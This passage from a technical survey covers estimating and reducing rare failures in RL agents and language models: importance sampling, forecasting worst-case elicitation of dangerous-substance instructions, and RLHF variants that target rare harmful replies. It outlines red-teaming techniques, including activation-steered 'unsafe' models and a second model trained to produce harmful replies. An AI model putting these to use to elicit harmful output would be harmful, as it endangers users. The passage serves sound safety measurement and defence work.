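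The coverage is an average over starting conditions. In the version of the warehouse where collisions happen only during shift changes, a lower bound of 100 holds for 99.9% of all trips but for only 90% of trips that begin during a shift change. Records from a different policy need importance weights here too.

### Searching for rare failures

In random testing, most episodes run under conditions in which the agent doesn't fail. Uesato and colleagues train a network to predict the probability of failure from an episode's starting conditions. The network learns from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often, because the finished agent fails too rarely to provide the training data. Their simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after training on fewer than 300,000. The method works only if the earlier versions failed under conditions similar to those in which the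 finished agent fails.

To find a failure, the tester draws many random starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. Engineers can study or train on the resulting example, but it doesn't show how common such failures are.

To estimate the failure rate, the tester chooses risky starts more often and corrects for it with weights. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability of starting condition $x$ and $f(x)$ the probability of failing from there, the estimate has the lowest variance when the tester draws starts in proportion to

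$$q(x)\propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

Each failure then has weight $p(x)/q(x)$. In practice, the predicted probability replaces $f$. The estimate stays unbiased even if the prediction is wrong, as long as every start that can lead to a failure has some chance of being selected.

Uesato and colleagues tried both methods on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car, where hitting a wall counted as a failure. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents.

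| Episodes needed | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of three, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of three, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor reduces the number of episodes needed less when the goal is to estimate a failure rate, because finding one failure takes only one bad start, while a reliable estimate requires samples of every kind of failure. But failure rates are useful for choosing between policies. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid, random testing produced no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Using the predictor, the researchers selected a version more than three times as reliable.

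A simpler search restarts the agent from conditions that made it fail during training. This search often found failures quickly, but it found none for one humanoid, because the agent had learned to handle those starting conditions but still had other failures.

### Unbiased estimates that are usually too low

Suppose half of Fast's collisions happen on trips that begin during shift changes, which make up 1% of all trips, and the predictor has learned to predict only these. The tester starts 990 of 1,000 trips during shift changes and ten at other times. With 99.5% probability, none of the ten ends in a collision, and the estimated collision rate is about 0.05%, half the true value. If one does, its weight of 99 raises the estimate to about 10%. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but an engineer who runs the test once will almost certainly underestimate the risk.

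*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very low error rates of language models, limits the weights by drawing a fixed share of samples from the distribution used in ordinary testing. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents very large weights, but a danger the predictor missed is still as rare in that 10% as in ordinary testing.

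It is hard to put a confidence level on an importance-sampling estimate because the sample may not include the weights that would reveal the error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) makes this point about estimates from limited simulations and proposes a version of importance sampling with finite-sample guarantees.

Searching for failures can help developers of driving systems even when it doesn't estimate the failure rate. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system in simulation, whereas earlier demonstrations had used simpler, academic planners. Adaptive stress testing and a diffusion model that generates failures both found rare failures where random testing found none. The paper then looked for patterns of sensor noise common to the failures, which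 could help engineers diagnose the cause.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model samples each token at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful response once in thousands of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

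Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare harmful responses with fewer samples. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample from this version, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. To keep the weights stable, they can blend the two models or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. An automated judge decides which responses are harmful, and importance sampling does not correct its mistakes.

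Reichherzer and colleagues instead exploit the change that safety training made to a model. Let $p_M$ be the next-token probabilities before the training and $p_N$ those after it. They define a family of models by

$$\log p_a=\log p_M+a\,(\log p_M-\log p_N)-\log Z,$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting $a=-1$ gives the safety-trained model, $a=0$ the original one, and a positive $a$ a model that moves further in the unsafe direction.

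In one test, a model had to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through its running time. At $a=4.5$, it failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts. These failures also show how fast the failure rate $P(a)$ changes, because

$$\frac{d}{da}\ln P(a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{d}{da}\ln p_a(Y)\;\Big|\;Y\text{ is a failure}\Big],$$

where $p_a(Y)$ is the probability of the complete response $Y$. The researchers extend this slope as a straight line back to $a=-1$ to estimate the rate after safety training.

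Importance sampling on the same 1,024 responses would give an unbiased estimate. The straight-line estimate can be biased because the slope may change. It still avoided some large errors when failures took several forms and the unsafe model did not reproduce all of them, but importance sampling was more accurate when failures took only one form. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The method estimated rates as low as one in 100,000 from about 1,000 labelled responses. It requires the full next-token probabilities of both models, which outside testers of a closed model usually lack.

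### Forecasting from the worst test queries

These estimates cover the prompts a tester chose, but a deployed model receives far more. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how bad the worst prompt in deployment will be. For each test query, they measure the probability $p$ that a response shows the unwanted behaviour, called the elicitation probability, and convert it into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, which Pérez Mendoza and Godin use to train policies, suggests that the highest score among $n$ queries rises roughly linearly with $\ln n$. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

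Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest 0.1% at least $10^{-4}$. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then shrinks the exponent by a third, so the forecast elicitation probability is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

The main experiment used generated queries that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

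The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, and 28% of forecasts missed by more than a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, that 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a line to ten points makes the forecast sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. Jones and colleagues did not attach uncertainty estimates to their forecasts, and suggest adding them as an improvement.

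Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment that sampled whole responses also gave accurate forecasts. In all the experiments, the test queries came from the same distribution as the later queries. Jones and colleagues left changes in that distribution to future work, including those caused by adversaries who adapt their queries to the model.

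## Rare bad outputs in language-model training

Tests and forecasts estimate how often a finished language model will misbehave. Lowering that rate requires training, and the standard training method maximises average return.

### RLHF as expected return

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of replies to the same prompt. Engineers then fit a reward model $r$, which scores each reply so that the predicted probability of people preferring reply $y$ to reply $y'$ is

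$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt. The prompt is the start state, each token is an action, the complete reply is an episode and its score is the return. The environment adds no randomness, because an action only appends a token to the text. Training adjusts the policy, which is the language model itself, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big],$$

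where $D$ is a collection of prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training. The logarithm averages to the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the second term penalises the policy for drifting away from fluent text.

Apart from that penalty, this is the expected return, averaged over prompts and the model's possible replies to each. If ordinary replies score 5 and one reply in a million scores −5, the bad reply lowers the average by 0.00001. If 1.2 billion people each received one reply a week, a one-in-a-million failure rate would produce 1,200 failures a week.

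### A second model that looks for bad replies

Standard training directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model happens to produce it. Zhao and colleagues (a different group from the one behind APO) respond with RePULSe, which trains a second language model to produce bad replies on purpose. Its target is the distribution

$$\pi_{\text{bad}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\eta\,r(x,y)},$$

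which favours replies that have a low reward but that the main model might still give. A larger $\eta$ favours low rewards more strongly. In the example above, with $\eta=2$, the odds of the bad reply rise by a factor of $e^{20}$, so a one-in-a-million reply makes up 99.8% of the target distribution.

At each step, RePULSe samples replies from the second model, uses importance weights to correct for how that model differs from the target, and lowers the log-probability of those replies under the main model. It also applies an ordinary RLHF update using the main model's own replies.

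When a single parameter, the log-odds, sets the probability $b$ of a bad reply, each tenfold reduction in $b$ takes the ordinary gradient ten times as many steps as the previous one. RePULSe's extra term follows the gradient of $\log b$, which is $1-b$ and stays close to 1 as $b$ shrinks, so each tenfold reduction takes about the same number of steps. This advantage lasts only while the second model can find the bad reply and the target still favours it. In this example, it ends when $b$ reaches about two in a billion.

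Zhao and colleagues first tried an ordinary policy gradient on the second model's replies, with the average reward of those replies as the baseline. The main model soon learned to give low-reward replies, because the least bad replies in a bad sample score above the sample's average and the update made them more likely. (The CVaR gradient avoids this by using the upper edge of the tail as its baseline.) RePULSe instead lowers the probability of every reply in the weighted sample.

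### Tests of RePULSe

The clearest test used DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, but a completion counted as bad if it contained any token from a fixed list of mostly swear words. Because there were only about 50,000 possible first tokens, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of a bad completion exactly.

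Standard training, with either PPO or a version of REINFORCE, reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level. The average reward was nearly identical for all the methods, so comparing averages would not have shown this difference.

The test had no penalty for drifting away from fluent text. Near the end of training, typical completions were "member member" and "contributor contributor", which the classifier rewarded.

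Two larger tests used 20,000 training prompts, a mixture of ordinary requests and attempts to provoke harmful replies. The replies were too long for an exact calculation, so Zhao and colleagues counted a reply as bad if its reward fell below a threshold. They chose each threshold by reading samples and set it low enough that most replies below it were egregiously bad.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
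|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 135 million | 1 billion |
| Maximum reply length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Reward of a bad reply | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| Test replies per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Random seeds | 10 | 5 |

These tests included the KL penalty, so the policy with the highest average return still gives some bad replies, and making them less likely lowers the average return. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average return and the probability of bad replies than PPO, REINFORCE and versions of REINFORCE with extra penalties for low rewards. For the smaller model, the improvement appeared only at low rates of bad replies. Every method used the same number of sampled replies, and because RePULSe also samples from its second model, it updated the main model half as often.

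The samples are too small to tell us much about one-in-a-million failures. Even 10,000 independent replies without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 0.03%, or 300 in a million. Zhao and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically optimised prompt endings. RePULSe appeared to reduce the share of successful attacks, but that test used only ten prompts.

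The result also depends on how far training has progressed. With a weaker KL penalty, the models took longer to converge, and standard methods with twice as many updates did far better than RePULSe. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to overtake the standard methods eventually, but lacked the computing power to check. They also warn that if a model already misbehaves very rarely, the second model may have little to learn from. A capable second model would also be a risk, because it would be trained to be harmful and someone could steal or leak it.

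### Training on the lowest-scoring replies

Whereas RePULSe adds a term to the average return, *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with a form of CVaR. Its method generates a batch of replies, keeps those with the lowest returns and trains on them with PPO. To avoid blindness to success, it starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive examples and uses the whole batch at first, then gradually shrinks the share it keeps, as in the schedule of Greenberg and colleagues.

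The update differs from the exact CVaR gradient because PPO compares each reply with a value network's estimate. A reply that scores above the estimate becomes more likely even if it is among the worst in the batch.

Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone and to continue online comments and other web text without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, and higher scores are better.

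| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Online comments | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Other web text | 2.56 | 2.83 |

On the two toxicity tasks, the improvement is more than three times the standard deviation across training runs. On film reviews it is less than twice the standard deviation, with only three runs per method. A single run with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, improved the film-review score from −1.51 to −1.11.

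These scores are averages over replies to difficult *prompts*. In reinforcement-learning terms, they measure the expected return from bad start states and, like any average, can obscure a rare disastrous outcome. The risk levels were also mild. Chaudhary and colleagues varied the risk level between 20% and 40% when comparing settings on film reviews. Lowering it from 40% to 20% raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76, but made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive text.

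Risk-averse training also beat ordinary RLHF on easier prompts. This is surprising because the method is supposed to sacrifice some average performance to improve the worst outputs. Part of the gain may come from moving further from the reference model.

### One model for several risk levels

An operator may want more caution for medical advice than for fiction, but training a separate model for each risk level is expensive. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes the risk level as an input. A small network turns the level into weights for mixing several sets of extra parameters, which add about 1% to the model's size. During training, they sample a risk level for each prompt and maximise CVaR at that level with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, while another network predicts the best threshold.

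This objective calculates CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always receives a harmful reply and the others never do. If the objective pooled all the replies, the worst 0.1% would all be harmful. When CVaR is calculated separately, that prompt has a weight of one in 1,000, just as it does in the expected return. The method therefore targets the worst replies to each prompt, but a rare prompt that always receives a bad reply can still have little effect on the average.

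Liu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model at risk levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested it at levels in between. The table gives the CVaR of a safety score, where higher is better. The other models in the table use the method of Chaudhary and colleagues.

| Training | 20% level | 40% level | 60% level | 80% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
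| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| 10% level only | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| 90% level only | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |

The adjustable model almost matches the separate ones, but so does the model trained only at 10%, and the differences are smaller than the variation between random seeds. On this task an operator has hardly any trade-off to adjust, and training that concentrates on bad replies seems to work better at every level tested. Adjustment may be more useful for film reviews, where at the 80% level the adjustable model scored 0.90 and the model trained at 10% scored 0.79, though these scores also varied widely between seeds.

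Stating the desired risk level in an untrained model's prompt worked poorly, with a safety score of 0.98 at the 20% level. The smallest tail used in training was 10% of replies, and a one-in-a-million reply would almost never appear in a sample from that tail.

### Limits on the average cost

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, each on its own set of human comparisons. The policy then maximises the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost, normally 0.

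As with other limits on an average, harmless replies can offset harmful ones. If an ordinary reply has a harm score of −5 and a harmful one has a score of 20, the average stays within the limit even when a fifth of all replies are harmful. If ordinary replies were even more harmless, at −10 each, the limit would allow a third of all replies to be harmful.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical test to Safe RLHF. The method, a Seldonian algorithm called HC-RLHF, trains a model and then uses separate test data to calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. It returns the model only if this bound is within the cost limit, so the probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most a chosen $\delta$.

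HC-RLHF bounds the average cost of a model's replies. Its high confidence concerns only sampling error in the estimate of that average, so a model can pass and still give the harmful replies in the example above. During training, the method requires the average cost plus $K$ standard deviations to stay within the limit. $K$ shrinks as the number of samples grows, unlike the multiplier in Cantelli's inequality, which has a similar form. With 4,000 test prompts and $\delta=10\%$, the allowance for the final test adds only about 0.04 to $K$, while covering 99% of replies with Cantelli's inequality takes almost 10 standard deviations.

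The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which can be badly wrong when a few replies have enormous costs. Chittepu and colleagues note that HC-RLHF could use Hoeffding's inequality instead if costs are bounded. They also assume that the mix of prompts users send stays the same after deployment.

The limit of 0 is also hard to interpret. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the cost of every reply would fit the data equally well. Safe RLHF includes extra training terms that push costs up for harmful replies and down for harmless ones, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out.

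In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta=10\%$, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the trials were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, just under the claimed limit of 10%. In a separate comparison with a 3-billion-parameter model, both methods met cost limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12. Each result in that comparison comes from a single run.

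### Comparing whole cost distributions

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) aim to control the whole distribution of costs, starting from first-order stochastic dominance. The new model's costs are stochastically smaller than the reference model's if, for every threshold, they are no more likely to exceed it. Every quantile and tail average of the new model's costs is then no higher than the reference model's.

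Full dominance is difficult to enforce, so their method, RAD, uses a weaker condition:

$$\int_0^1w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

Here $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ and $Q_\pi(q)$ are the cost quantiles of the two models, $\kappa$ is the required improvement and $w$ sets the weight of each quantile. Equal weights correspond to the average cost, and weights on only the highest quantiles correspond to CVaR. RAD calculates a gradient by treating the comparison as a smoothed optimal transport problem, which matches the quantiles of one distribution to those of the other.

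Because of the plus sign, the condition counts only improvements, so a model can satisfy it even if its worst replies become far worse. Suppose every reply from the reference model has a cost of 0, while the new model's replies have a cost of −11 in 99% of cases and 1,000 in the rest. The improvements add up to 10.89, which satisfies RAD with equal weights and $\kappa=10$. Safe RLHF with a limit of −10 would reject this model, because its average cost is −0.89, which is above the limit.

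The fall in average cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations. Any model that lowers the average by $\kappa$ therefore satisfies RAD's condition with equal weights, but a model can also satisfy it without lowering the average that much, so this version is looser than a limit on the mean. The same problem arises when the weights are on the tail, where improvements in one part can hide deteriorations in another. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the corresponding risk measure falls by at least $\kappa$ if no quantile gets worse, and report that deteriorations typically shrink towards zero by the end of training.

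The paper compared RAD with Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter model, using three random seeds. The cost model classified replies as safe or unsafe. A separate language model compared the methods on prompts from HarmBench, which are designed to provoke harmful replies and were not used in training.

| Training | Safe replies | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
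| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30% | 21% |

The remaining HarmBench comparisons were ties. Equal weights did not help, as expected from a looser version of the same constraint. CVaR weights increased the share of safe replies and improved the tail of the cost distribution, but they made the average cost worse than under Safe RLHF and the replies less helpful. Their lead on HarmBench was smaller than the variation between seeds. Power weights, which rise smoothly towards the highest costs, had a clearer lead on HarmBench and kept helpfulness about the same.

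### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Some training methods deliberately favour the opposite tail. For a maths problem or a piece of code, a program can check several attempts and keep one that works, so a developer may care only whether at least one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, known as pass@k, is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

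If training maximises the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds, the objective is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the success rate of a single attempt. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. With ten attempts and a success rate of 90%, this is $10^{-8}$, so training has almost no gradient for removing the remaining 10% of failures.

For scores other than right and wrong, the same objective is the expected best score among $k$ replies,

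$$\int_0^1k\,u^{k-1}\,Q_R(u)\,du,$$

where $Q_R(u)$ is the quantile of the reward. At $k=10$, the worst half of all replies have a total weight of one in 1,024. RAD's power weights follow exactly the same curve, $kq^{k-1}$, but apply it to costs. They therefore correspond to the expected *highest* cost among $k$ replies.

Consider a model that scores 100 on one reply in ten and −100 on the others. Its average score is −80, but the expected best of ten replies is about 30, so it would beat a model that always scores 20 under the pass@k objective with k = 10. Preferring the first model is right if a reliable checker selects the best reply and the discarded replies do no harm, but wrong if the user receives the first reply or the attempts are actions in the real world.

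### Failures outside the measured tail

All methods that target bad replies depend on a model to recognise them. If the reward model gives a harmful reply a good score, that reply never enters the tail, and neither CVaR nor RePULSe will act on it. A test that uses the same scores will miss it too. The fixed word list in the DistilGPT2 experiment avoided this problem, but it could detect only the words it contained.

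A reward model's false alarms matter more as harmful replies become rarer. Suppose one reply in a million is harmful, and the reward model wrongly gives a very low score to one harmless reply in 1,000. That produces about 1,000 false alarms for every harmful reply, so training on the lowest scores mostly teaches the language model to avoid harmless text. A smaller risk level therefore requires a more accurate reward model as well as more data.

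Liu and colleagues checked their results with a separate judge, a 31-billion-parameter language model that compared replies. Its judgements broadly agreed with the original scores. This makes it less likely that the gains only reflect quirks of one reward model, though both judges could make the same errors.

The choice of prompts imposes a similar limit, including on forecasts of rare behaviours. Zhao and colleagues drew their test prompts from the same collections as their training prompts. The HarmBench test of RAD is stronger because its prompts came from elsewhere, but it still covers only the kinds of harm its designers thought of. HC-RLHF's guarantee can weaken after deployment if people rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, or if requests that were rare in training become common.

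None of the papers on RePULSe, risk-averse and risk-conditioned training, HC-RLHF or RAD reports that a frontier developer uses its objective. The largest model in their experiments has 8 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether RePULSe would work on frontier models.
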